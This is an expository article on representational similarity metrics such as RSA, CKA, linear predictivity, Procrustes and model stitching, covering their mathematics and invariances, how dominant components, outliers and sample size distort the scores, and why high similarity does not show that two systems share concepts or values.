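# What representational similarity metrics can and cannot show about shared concepts and values

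## What do the four similarity methods compute, and what are they taken to show?

Representational similarity metrics measure how similar the internal activity of two systems is when both respond to the same inputs. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. Neuroscientists use the metrics to compare brain areas, individuals and species, and to test computational models of the brain. Machine-learning researchers use them to find out whether networks that start from different random weights, or learn from different data, end up with similar internal layers. People often conclude from a high score that the two systems share concepts, and a reader who worries about how an AI system will act may also hope that it shares our values. How far a high score supports either idea depends first on what the metrics compute.

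*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty measures. Four approaches matter most for claims about shared concepts: representational similarity analysis (RSA), centered kernel alignment (CKA), linear prediction and model stitching.

### Two matrices with no common columns

All four methods start with a matrix of responses for each system being compared. A researcher presents n inputs, such as photographs, and records the activity of p units in response to each. The units can be artificial neurons in one layer of a network, recorded nerve cells, or the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures. The n-by-p matrix has one row per input and one column per unit, and it is the system's representation of those inputs. The researcher presents the same inputs to both systems, so the rows of their matrices line up, but the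 columns do not.

The order of the units in a network layer is arbitrary. If an engineer shuffles the units and carries their connections along, the network computes the same function as before. But Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that subtracting the shuffled matrix from the original gives a large difference, so subtraction makes a network and its reordered copy look different. Two systems also rarely have the same number of units. Reordering the units may not be enough to match two networks, because one might separate animals from vehicles with a single unit while another spreads the distinction over fifty.

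Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most existing measures by how they get around this problem. Some, such as linear regression, learn an explicit mapping from the units of one system to the units of the other. Others, including RSA and CKA, compare how the inputs relate to one another in each system, without comparing units.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA correlates two tables of distances. The researcher takes every pair of inputs and computes how far apart their two rows lie in the first system's activity matrix. This fills a symmetric n-by-n table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with n(n−1)/2 separate entries. The second system gets a table of its own. The researcher then writes the entries of each table out as a list, v(D), and correlates the lists:

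$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}\big(v(D^X),\,v(D^Y)\big)$$

Researchers can choose both the distance and the correlation. Klabunde and colleagues report that Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who proposed RSA in 2008, used the Pearson correlation between pairs of activity patterns to fill the tables and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the tables. Euclidean distance is a common alternative to the Pearson correlation.

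For example, system A might have one unit that responds to a dog, a wolf and a car with activity 0, 1 and 4, while system B has one unit that responds with 0, 2 and 9. The distances in A are 1 between dog and wolf, 3 between wolf and car, and 4 between dog and car. In B they are 2, 7 and 9. The three pairs rank in the same order in both systems, so the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, the highest possible score. It would still be 1 if B's response to the car were 1,000 instead of 9. The distances also don't show which features the units respond to. A's unit might track the size of the pictured object, while B's tracks its top speed.

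### Centered kernel alignment

CKA replaces distances with inner products. The researcher first centres each column, which means subtracting each unit's average over the n inputs, and then multiplies every pair of rows together, unit by unit, and adds up the products. The sum is large when two inputs push the same units in the same direction. For representations X and Y this gives two n-by-n tables, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between them:

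$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Scores run from 0 to 1. In the second form of the equation, the numerator is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of X and every unit of Y. Comparing inputs therefore gives the same score as comparing units, and there is no need to match units of X to units of Y. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced the measure to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), though statisticians already knew the linear version as the RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear version and got similar results in most experiments, so "CKA" on its own usually means the linear one.

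On the dog, wolf and car responses, CKA between A and B is 0.999. It drops to 0.94 when the car response is 1,000, because CKA depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their order. CKA also weights each direction of activity by the variance along it.

### Linear prediction and Procrustes

Linear predictivity takes the mapping route. The researcher tries to reconstruct each column of X as a weighted sum of the columns of Y and reports the share of variance that the best weights B explain:

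$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

When neuroscientists compare a network with a brain, Y usually holds a network layer's activity and X holds the brain responses. They fit the weights on some of the stimuli, normally with a penalty on extreme weights, and score the predictions on stimuli they held back.

Williams and colleagues stress that the direction of prediction matters. Suppose X has one unit and Y has two, a copy of X's unit and an independent unit with the same variance. Y then predicts X perfectly, with an R² of 1, but X predicts only half the variance in Y. CKA is symmetric and gives 0.71 for the same pair. So a network that "explains" a brain area may also represent much that the brain area does not.

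Orthogonal Procrustes also fits a mapping but permits only rotations and reflections, Q, of the whole activity space:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F$$

Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one system's representation to fit the other's as closely as possible. Unlike regression weights, a rotation cannot amplify a faint signal in one system to match a strong signal in the other. Zero means a perfect match, and larger numbers mean a worse one. If one system has fewer units, the researcher pads its matrix with columns of zeros. Williams and colleagues show that this measure behaves as a true distance, in the sense that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. The usual RSA and CKA scores lack this guarantee, so high scores between a network and monkey cortex and between monkey and human cortex do not determine how similar the network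 is to human cortex.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests a combination of two networks by running it. The researcher cuts one network, the sender, after some layer and keeps the early part f. From the other network, the receiver, the researcher keeps the late part g. Between them goes a small new layer s, the stitch, often just a linear map. Both networks stay frozen and only the stitch trains, usually on the receiver's own task. The score is the performance of the combined network,

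$$\text{performance}\,(g\circ s\circ f),$$

set against the performance of the receiver when it is whole. If the combination loses little accuracy, the late layers of the receiver can work with what the early layers of the sender produce, once the stitch has translated it.

Regression finds the weights that best reproduce the other system's activity, whereas stitching finds the weights that best produce correct outputs. Stitching doesn't penalize errors in the activity that don't affect the output of the receiver's later layers. It is therefore the only one of the four methods whose score involves a readout, the later computation that turns a representation into an output or choice. The meaning of a good result depends heavily on how much the stitch can learn by itself.

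### What each score leaves out

A measure is invariant to a change in a representation if that change never alters the score. Invariance is necessary, since a measure whose score depended on the order of the units would be useless. But choosing an invariance also means deciding in advance that some differences do not matter. The table covers three changes. A rotation turns the whole cloud of activity patterns and keeps all distances between them. Uniform scaling multiplies all activity by one positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch, squash and shear the cloud, as long as it doesn't flatten any direction completely.

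| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance and rank correlation | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| RSA, original version | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Linear predictivity (R²) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for the predictor, changes for the target |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | unchanged | changes, unless both matrices first get the same overall size | changes |
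| Stitching with an unrestricted linear stitch | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for the sender |

The original version of RSA is the exception because a Pearson correlation between two patterns first subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average. For stitching, the entries hold in principle, because a linear stitch can learn to undo any linear change in its input.

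There is a decent argument for ignoring every invertible linear map. The next layer of a network multiplies the activity X by a weight matrix W. If X is replaced by XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W by $A^{-1}W$, the product is unchanged, so the network behaves identically. Earlier work on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a method that finds the best-correlated weighted sums of two sets of units, relied on this reasoning.

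Kornblith and colleagues rejected invariance to all invertible linear maps, chiefly because of what happens when units outnumber inputs. Suppose two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, and the inputs' activity patterns are linearly independent in each layer, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An invertible linear map then turns one layer into the other, so a measure that ignores all such maps must give both layers the same score against any third representation, whatever the layers contain. With 1,000 images and 2,000 units, regressions from a trained layer and from random noise both reach an R² of 1 on the images used for the fit. Researchers usually guard against this in regression by testing on held-out images, but they normally compute CCA without such a test. The problem can arise in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with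 more units than their training set has examples.

They had two further reasons for wanting a measure that takes scale into account. First, training by gradient descent depends on the scale of the activity, because a network learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Second, scale seems to carry meaningful information, because networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which activity varies most across inputs. A measure that ignores scale scores two networks that match only in these large components the same as two that match only in tiny ones.

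"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compared the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from a different random start. For each layer in one copy, the test checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the best variant of CCA 15.1 per cent. But on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and a version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The test also assumes that layers at equal depth should be the most similar. The results support using CKA to find corresponding layers, but they don't show that it detects shared concepts.

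Even the modest invariances limit what a measure can compare. Klabunde and colleagues note that any measure that ignores the order of the units is unfit for comparing outputs. Suppose one classifier labels every cat and dog correctly, and another labels every dog "cat" and every cat "dog". Their output matrices differ only by a swap of columns, so CKA gives them a perfect score of 1.

### How closely RSA and CKA are related

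Researchers sometimes report RSA and CKA side by side, as if each checked the other. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that they are nearly the same calculation. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs i and j can be written with inner products alone:

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

Centring the distance table makes each row and each column sum to zero. This removes the first term, which is constant along each row, and the second, which is constant along each column. It leaves the centred table of inner products, multiplied by −2. Both tables being compared have this factor, so it does not affect the cosine between them. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and a cosine comparison is therefore exactly equal to linear CKA.

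Most published RSA skips the centring, and RSA and CKA can then give different scores. For example, if one system places dog, wolf and car at 1, −1 and 0 and another places them at 1, 1 and −2, CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and the plain cosine between these lists is 1/3. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane can give a lower uncentred cosine. A Pearson or Spearman correlation between the same two lists is −1. The same pair of representations can therefore score 0, 1/3 or −1, depending on choices that a paper may mention only in its methods. The proof does not extend to RSA with Spearman's correlation, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyse.

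The versions tend to agree more on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a brain-imaging study of scene perception, repeated its analysis with CKA in place of Pearson-based RSA. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across regions of cortex, though CKA gave higher values for the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, part of the visual system, and lower values for early visual areas. This agreement shows that the result holds under both formulas, but it is weak corroboration because both use the same pairwise relations among the same inputs.

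### From a score to shared values

The route from a similarity score to a claim about values passes through four statements:

1. Two systems receive a high similarity score on some set of inputs.
2. The same information about those inputs is present in both.
3. Both systems use the same concepts.
4. Both systems have the same values.

Here, a concept is a distinction among inputs that a system represents and uses in its computation. A value is whatever determines how a system ranks outcomes or options when it chooses.

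For at least some measures, a perfect score does show that two representations carry the same information. If linear CKA is exactly 1, the representations differ only by a rotation, a uniform scaling and a shift, so whatever a linear readout can extract from one for those inputs, another linear readout can extract from the other. In practice, scores fall short of 1, and a score of 0.8 does not show what information is missing or whether the shortfall can be read as a fifth of it.

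Under the definition of a concept, a system must use the information it represents. A layer may encode a photograph's background colour even though no later computation depends on it, and two layers can match partly because both encode it. RSA, CKA and linear predictivity don't measure whether later computation uses the information, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that models with highly similar representations can still produce different outputs. Values also require a ranking of options. Two chess players may see the same threats and weak pawns, but if one plays to win and the other plays to let a child win, they would rank the moves in nearly opposite order.

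Different researchers rely on different parts of this chain. Kornblith and colleagues claim little beyond the score itself. They use CKA to find corresponding layers, and call measuring similarity between representations an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation an index should measure.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the RSA distance matrix as capturing which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it de-emphasizes. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, hold that such matrices characterize representations in brains and models, and that comparing them is a way to test computational models. Both claims are reasonable. Later processing could easily use a distinction that corresponds to a large distance, and wrongly predicted distances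 are evidence against a model. But the matrix does not show whether later processing actually uses the distinction.

Applied studies tend to describe matches as shared representations. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* correlates people's judgements of how similar objects are with patterns of brain activity, and presents the matches as "shared representations between brain and behavior". Because the judgements are behaviour, this comparison is closer to how representations are used than a match between two hidden layers would be. *Representational maps in the brain* recounts an influential comparison of human and monkey inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. The measurements were brain scans in one species and single-cell recordings in the other, so individual units could not be compared. Dujmović,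 Bowers and colleagues, who criticize how people use the method, describe the underlying question in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* as whether different systems represent the world in a similar manner. "Represent" can mean carrying information or using a concept, and much of the disagreement over these scores depends on which meaning an author intends.

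None of these works draws a conclusion about values. Stitching comes closest to measuring choice because the combined network produces an output, but the score is accuracy on a task the experimenter picked.

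## How can a few dimensions or data points decide the score?

A similarity score condenses two large matrices of activity into one number, and most scores give some parts of the matrices more weight than others. High-variance directions count for more than low-variance ones, and inputs that produce very strong activity count for more than ordinary inputs. The system's own decisions may depend on low-variance directions that have little effect on the score.

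### Why CKA squares the variance

Principal component analysis splits a centred activity matrix X into separate directions. Each direction i has a variance, $\lambda_i$ (up to a constant factor that cancels below), and a profile, $u_i$, which lists where each of the n inputs falls along that direction, scaled to length 1. The table of inner products between inputs is then a weighted sum built from the profiles, $K=\sum_i\lambda_i u_iu_i^\top$. The second system's table splits in the same way, with variances $\mu_j$ and profiles $w_j$. Putting both into the formula for CKA gives

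$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Each pair of components contributes the squared cosine between their profiles, multiplied by both variances. If the two systems share a component, its variance is multiplied in once for each system, so the component is weighted by the square of its variance.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what this means for a single component. Take a copy of X, called $\tilde X_k$, and replace component k with random noise of the same variance. If there are many inputs, the noise barely correlates with the other components (with few inputs, chance correlations are a problem of their own), and

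$$\text{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Procrustes weights the components differently. After the best rotation of X onto Y, some angle remains between the two matrices, and the cosine of that angle is the normalized Bures similarity:

$$\text{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

The nuclear norm, $\|\cdot\|_*$, adds up a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. The numerator of CKA adds up the squares of the same singular values. Without the square, each component counts in proportion to its variance:

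$$\text{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Suppose a layer has four components with variances 10, 1, 1 and 1. The variances add up to 13 and their squares to 103. If a copy of the layer has one small component replaced with noise, its CKA with the original is 102/103, or 0.99, and its Bures similarity is 12/13, or 0.92. If the network's decision depended only on that component, the copy would have lost everything relevant to the decision, but CKA would still be almost perfect. The table also includes angular versions of both measures, which convert the cosine into an angle and rescale it so that 1 still means a perfect match.

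| Replaced by noise | CKA | Angular CKA | Bures similarity | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small component | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| All three small components | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| The large component | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

If the four variances were equal, CKA and Bures similarity would both be 0.75 after the loss of any one component, so the gap between them comes entirely from the unequal variances. Linear regression behaves like Bures similarity here. Predicting X from the copy with one small component missing gives an R² of 12/13, because regression weights each component of the target by its variance and ignores the variances in the predictor.

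Cloos and colleagues made the same replacement, one component at a time, in five sets of recordings from monkeys. The scores closely followed the predicted curves.

### Noise that scores like a brain

The same researchers also tested how high a score could get without the information the animals needed for their tasks. They started with a matrix of random noise, the same shape as a recording, and adjusted its entries by gradient ascent until its similarity to the recording was close to 1. As the similarity rose, they trained linear classifiers to decode task variables from the artificial matrix and compared their accuracy on held-out data with the accuracy of decoding from the real recording.

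Two of the monkey recordings came from the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field, while the animals judged either the colour or the motion of a field of dots and ignored the other feature. The rest came from motor cortex as monkeys reached, inferior temporal cortex as they viewed objects, and the visual areas V1 and V2 as they viewed textures.

In the frontal eye field data, the classifier had to identify whether the animal was supposed to attend to colour or motion. Noise tuned for CKA reached scores near 1, but the classifier's accuracy on it stayed clearly below its accuracy on the real recording. Linear regression had the same problem when the researchers used neither held-out data nor a penalty on large weights. With both safeguards, it still failed at some penalty strengths. A near-perfect score can therefore coexist with a much weaker encoding of the variable that the task depends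 on, though the information isn't necessarily absent, since accuracy below the recording's level can still beat chance.

These matrices are artificial, since nobody builds a model of the brain by gradient ascent on CKA. They show that a high score can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. During optimization, the noise always picked up the recording's highest-variance component first. Small components appeared only at very high scores when the target was CKA, and much earlier when it was angular Procrustes. Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same component variances and got nearly the same curves. The order therefore depends mostly on how unevenly the variance is spread, though the researchers acknowledge that some of it may also reflect the optimization method. Because uneven spreads are common, the result seems less unusual than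 the artificial matrices might suggest.

The threshold for a good score also varied between measures and recordings. For each combination, the researchers marked the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to the accuracy obtained from the recording itself. In the prefrontal data, this score ranged from below 0.5 for one measure to almost 1 for another. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 in the prefrontal data and above 0.8 in the frontal eye field. A similarity of 0.8 could therefore be more than enough for one pair of systems and too low for another.

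When two scores were steered at once on the frontal eye field data, the only recording for which this comparison is reported, a high angular Procrustes score required a high CKA score, but CKA could be high without a high Procrustes score. The second row of the table shows the same pattern, with CKA at 0.97 and angular Procrustes at 0.56. CKA and a common uncentred form of RSA were mostly independent, even though centring the distance tables makes the two scores identical.

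The choice of measure can also change a conclusion about real models. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, on the two dot-judging tasks, using three architectures and three activation functions. Different measures ranked different networks as most similar to the monkeys' neurons and gave different results on whether the networks cleared two baselines. The first baseline was the similarity between two separate groups of neurons from the same recording. The second was the similarity between the recording and a version of it averaged over all experimental conditions, which keeps only the activity common to every kind of trial. If a network beats such a baseline on one measure and fails on another, anyone who calls it "brain-like" needs to name the measure and give a reason for choosing it.

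### Moving some of the points

A dominant direction can also come from a subset of the inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to CKA when some of the inputs shift together. Divide the inputs into a group S, which makes up a share ρ of the total, and the rest. Leave S where it is, and move the activity for every other input by a distance c in one fixed direction. As c grows, CKA between the original representation and the shifted copy approaches

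$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\operatorname{mean}\|x\|^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

The factor on the left depends only on how many points stayed in place. It is 1 when half of them did and close to 0 when only a few did. The middle factor compares the size of the average activity pattern in S, $\bar x_S$, with the typical size of a pattern in the whole set. Because the data are centred, this ratio is large only if S was already well separated from the other inputs before the shift. The quantity under the square root is the participation ratio, which estimates how many components effectively share the variance. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance and p if p components share it equally. For variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 169/103, or about 1.6.

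A big enough shift makes the difference between S and the other points outweigh every other direction of variation. CKA then measures little except how prominent that difference already was in the original representation, and the arrangement of points within each group has almost no effect on the score.

The formula doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. If the shift is at right angles to the next layer's weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the CKA between the original and shifted representations still drops sharply.

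A single outlier can bring the score close to zero. Moving one point away from the others is equivalent to moving all the others away from it, so ρ becomes 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25, and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the centre, the score's limit is about 5/10,000, or 0.0005, even though the two matrices match in 9,999 of their 10,000 rows.

Davari and colleagues tried this on a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They shifted the activity in the last layer before the output for one category at a time, in a direction that crossed no boundary between categories. CKA quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still label more than 90 per cent of the images correctly from both the original and the shifted activity. Moving one image had the same effect, but it had to be moved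 much farther.

They also manipulated the scores of a working network directly. They took a network with 85.9 per cent accuracy and trained it further to reproduce its own earlier outputs while pushing the CKA between its layers towards a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent after they maximized the similarity between all layers, and 85.4 per cent after they minimized it. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The drop was larger in an image classifier built as a Transformer, where minimizing the scores lowered accuracy from 88.7 to 85.2 per cent.

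In the network with maximized similarity, the optimizer raised the scores by the method described in the theorem, although nobody had specified that method. A plot of the last hidden layer showed a set of images from one category displaced far from all the other images.

So two layers can get a high similarity score and support almost the same accuracy while having very different internal geometry. Davari and colleagues also found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained to memorize random labels, and an untrained one. The filters in those layers, the small patterns that each unit responds to, were plainly different, and the three networks' features were not equally useful to other classifiers.

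The researchers say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They are most worried about cases where nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, such as models downloaded from the internet. That seems the right reading of the manipulation experiments, but the theorem applies to any large shift, whether or not someone engineered it.

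### How a few images can make hundreds of layers look alike

Large shifts do arise unintentionally. When researchers compared the layers within very deep or very wide image classifiers, they found long runs of consecutive layers whose CKA with one another was close to 1, which appear as bright blocks on a grid of scores. When they trained the same architecture again from a different random start, the blocks reappeared, but their layers had little in common with those in the first network's block.

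Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of images. Inside a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance. As that share approaches 100%, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. A few images have values on this component orders of magnitude above the median. In one network these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another that differed only in its random initialization, they had white ones.

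The researchers checked that the colour was responsible by filling a whole image with the colour of its top left pixel. A plain blue square activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photograph had, while a plain white square had far less effect. The second network responded more strongly to white than to blue.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10 per cent most dominant images before computing CKA, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they tested this way. In one run, removing 1 per cent was enough. The high scores within a network reflected a strong response to blue or white backgrounds that its layers did share. They were not evidence that the layers treat images alike in general, because they depended on a small fraction of the images. The low scores between networks could also mislead, because two networks that respond strongly to different backgrounds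 can score low even if they represent everything else similarly.

The dominant component was also unnecessary for good performance. When the researchers added a training penalty for any layer whose first component exceeded 20 per cent of the variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. Accuracy rose slightly on some tasks, though the penalty may have helped in other ways. Training on images with randomly altered colours also reduced the blocks. These findings come from networks that are large relative to their training data, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how far they extend to models trained on much larger and more varied datasets.

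### Why training makes some features dominant

A classifier that relies on background colour is at least suspect. A more awkward case is a network that uses two features equally but represents one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built such cases deliberately in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to report two independent features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned to report both with perfect accuracy on new examples.

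The researchers then looked at the last hidden layer, where the difficult computation is done and the network only needs to read out two binary answers. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance there and the hard feature about 5 per cent. If each feature had its own principal component, this tenfold difference in variance would become a hundredfold difference in weight under CKA.

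Both features mattered to the output. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answers about one feature without changing its answers about the other by pushing the layer's activity along the direction associated with the first. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller push, which makes sense if the network encodes that feature with less variance. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network's answers about the easy feature were still perfect, but its answers about the hard feature were no better than guessing until they kept at least four.

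Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its variance keeps growing long after they have mastered it. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The rest arises because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The intermediate steps differ, and no linear map turns one set into the other. Having several ways to compute a hard feature spreads its variance over more dimensions. Training on the hard feature first and also counting all the activity related to its inputs eliminated the imbalance.

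A feature present in 10 per cent of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the networks output both accurately. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to take up more variance.

This bias has exceptions, however. In one experiment, residual networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. These networks are image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its result to a copy of its input. Some small networks also developed a slight bias towards the harder feature when trained with both Adam, a common optimizer, and dropout, which switches off random units. These exceptions make the problem harder to correct for, because researchers can't safely assume that the dominant feature is the simplest one.

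The same imbalance affects RSA scores. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features, and found that two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that only read out single inputs. In a related comparison in the 2025 paper, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked almost the same as one trained on the easy task alone, and very different from one trained on the hard task alone. Ranking these networks by RSA would put the wrong ones together. The pattern held with Euclidean distances and, in the 2024 experiments, with cosine distances.

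Weighting by variance has a reasonable defence. In the 2024 experiments, new classifiers trained on a network's activity relied mainly on the easy feature when both features predicted the new label well. The amount of variance is therefore some evidence of what a new learner would pick up from a representation. However, a claim about shared concepts requires knowing what the network's existing readout uses, which is a separate question.

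It is unknown whether brains have the same biases. If they do, Lampinen and colleagues warn, two people's brain activity could match closely because it agrees on a few dominant features. Researchers also often set the ceiling for a model's score at how well one individual's brain activity predicts another's. If two brains compute a hard feature in incompatible ways, that feature doesn't count toward the ceiling, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing it.

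### What the remedies give up

Angular CKA is the easiest remedy to apply and changes the least. In the example with four components, it lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.91, which makes the loss easier to notice. It also behaves as a true distance. But converting a cosine into an angle never changes which of two scores is higher, so angular CKA ranks models in the same order as CKA. The same conversion accounts for part of the apparent advantage of angular Procrustes, since by itself it lowers Bures similarity from 0.92 to 0.75.

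Procrustes changes the weights themselves and can therefore change a ranking. The price is more sensitivity to small components that contain only noise, which is a real concern with brain recordings. Davari and colleagues suggest using it alongside CKA, partly because its meaning is easier to state. It does not solve the problem of outliers, however. Repeating the calculation behind their theorem for Bures similarity gives a limit of

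$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\|x\|^2}}$$

For one point among 10,000 that began at a typical distance from the centre, this is 0.01, which is higher than the corresponding CKA but still close to no similarity.

Whitening goes further and rescales every component to the same variance before the comparison. CKA on whitened data is a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). In the example, losing any one of the four components would leave a score of 0.75. Whitening also limits the effect of shifting a group of points. The shift doesn't change any weighted sum of units whose weights are orthogonal to its direction, so it can reduce the match in at most one of the layer's p dimensions.

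Predicting each network's activity from the other's also helps when irrelevant activity hides a real match. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks that solve a task differently from a reference network. They noticed that a network could appear different while keeping the reference solution if it added a lot of unrelated activity. Suppose both networks have the same four underlying signals and the second adds very strong noise. They calculate that CKA over 10,000 inputs would be at most about 0.02. Predicting the noisy network from the reference gives an R² of about 0.0004, but predicting the reference from the noisy network still gives 1. CCA also detects the match, though it takes some extra computation.

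But whitening lets a faint component made of measurement noise count as much as the strongest signal. It also makes the score invariant to every invertible linear map, which brings back Kornblith and colleagues' objection about layers with at least as many units as inputs. Davari and colleagues reply that many layers don't meet that condition, including the last layers of large networks, which often have far fewer units than the dataset has inputs. They see no reason to rule out the invariance in those cases. In their test, multiplying a set of artificial representations by a random invertible matrix lowered linear CKA to about 0, although the original could be recovered exactly. Whitening is therefore most defensible with narrow layers, many inputs and little noise, conditions that some artificial networks and few brain recordings meet.

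Researchers can also leave the variances unchanged and compute the score with and without the dominant inputs, as Nguyen and colleagues did. A large change shows that the score depended on those inputs, though removing them also discards any real similarity between the systems on those inputs. This check would not detect the imbalance between easy and hard features, because the easy feature accounts for most of the variance across all the inputs.

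## How much of a score comes from sample size, network size and choice of inputs?

Two unrelated sets of data can have a CKA score close to 1 when a researcher records many units but shows few inputs, which is normal in brain imaging and fairly common with large networks. Scores also go up when researchers search more layers for the best match. Statistical corrections exist for both effects, but they don't help when the chosen inputs make two different features vary together.

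### Why unrelated noise scores 0.99

Suppose X and Y are matrices of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each with n inputs and p units. The inner product of an input with itself is a sum of p squares, which is about p. The inner product of two different inputs is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and leave a total around √p in size. With 10,000 units, the diagonal entries in X's table of inner products are about 10,000 and the others are around 100 in size. Dividing by p makes these about 1 and 0.01, so the table is nearly the identity matrix. Y's table is too, so the cosine between them is close to 1, although all they have in common is that each input resembles itself more than any other input.

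The size of the effect follows from the average numerator and denominator of CKA. Centring leaves n−1 independent values in each column. The numerator adds up p² squared inner products between a column of X and a column of Y, and each averages n−1. In the denominator, a column paired with itself contributes (n−1)(n+1) and a column paired with a different one contributes n−1, which adds up to p(n−1)(n+p). So for unrelated data

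$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p^2(n-1)}{p(n-1)(n+p)}=\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 100 inputs and 10,000 units, this is 0.99. Getting the chance score down to 0.05 would take 190,000 inputs.

If the systems have different numbers of units, the chance score is the product of $\sqrt{p_1/(n+p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2/(n+p_2)}$. For example, a researcher might record 500 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) while a person looks at 720 images. If the brain data were pure noise and each layer's activity were spread evenly over all its dimensions, the data would score about 0.41 against a layer of 512 units and 0.64 against a layer of 100,000. The larger layer would look more brain-like only because it has more units.

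Scores from real activity are usually less inflated than the number of units suggests, because a few components have most of the variance. When variances are unequal, the participation ratio, which is the effective number of components, replaces p in the calculation. If 10,000 units have a participation ratio of 25, the chance score with 100 inputs is 0.2.

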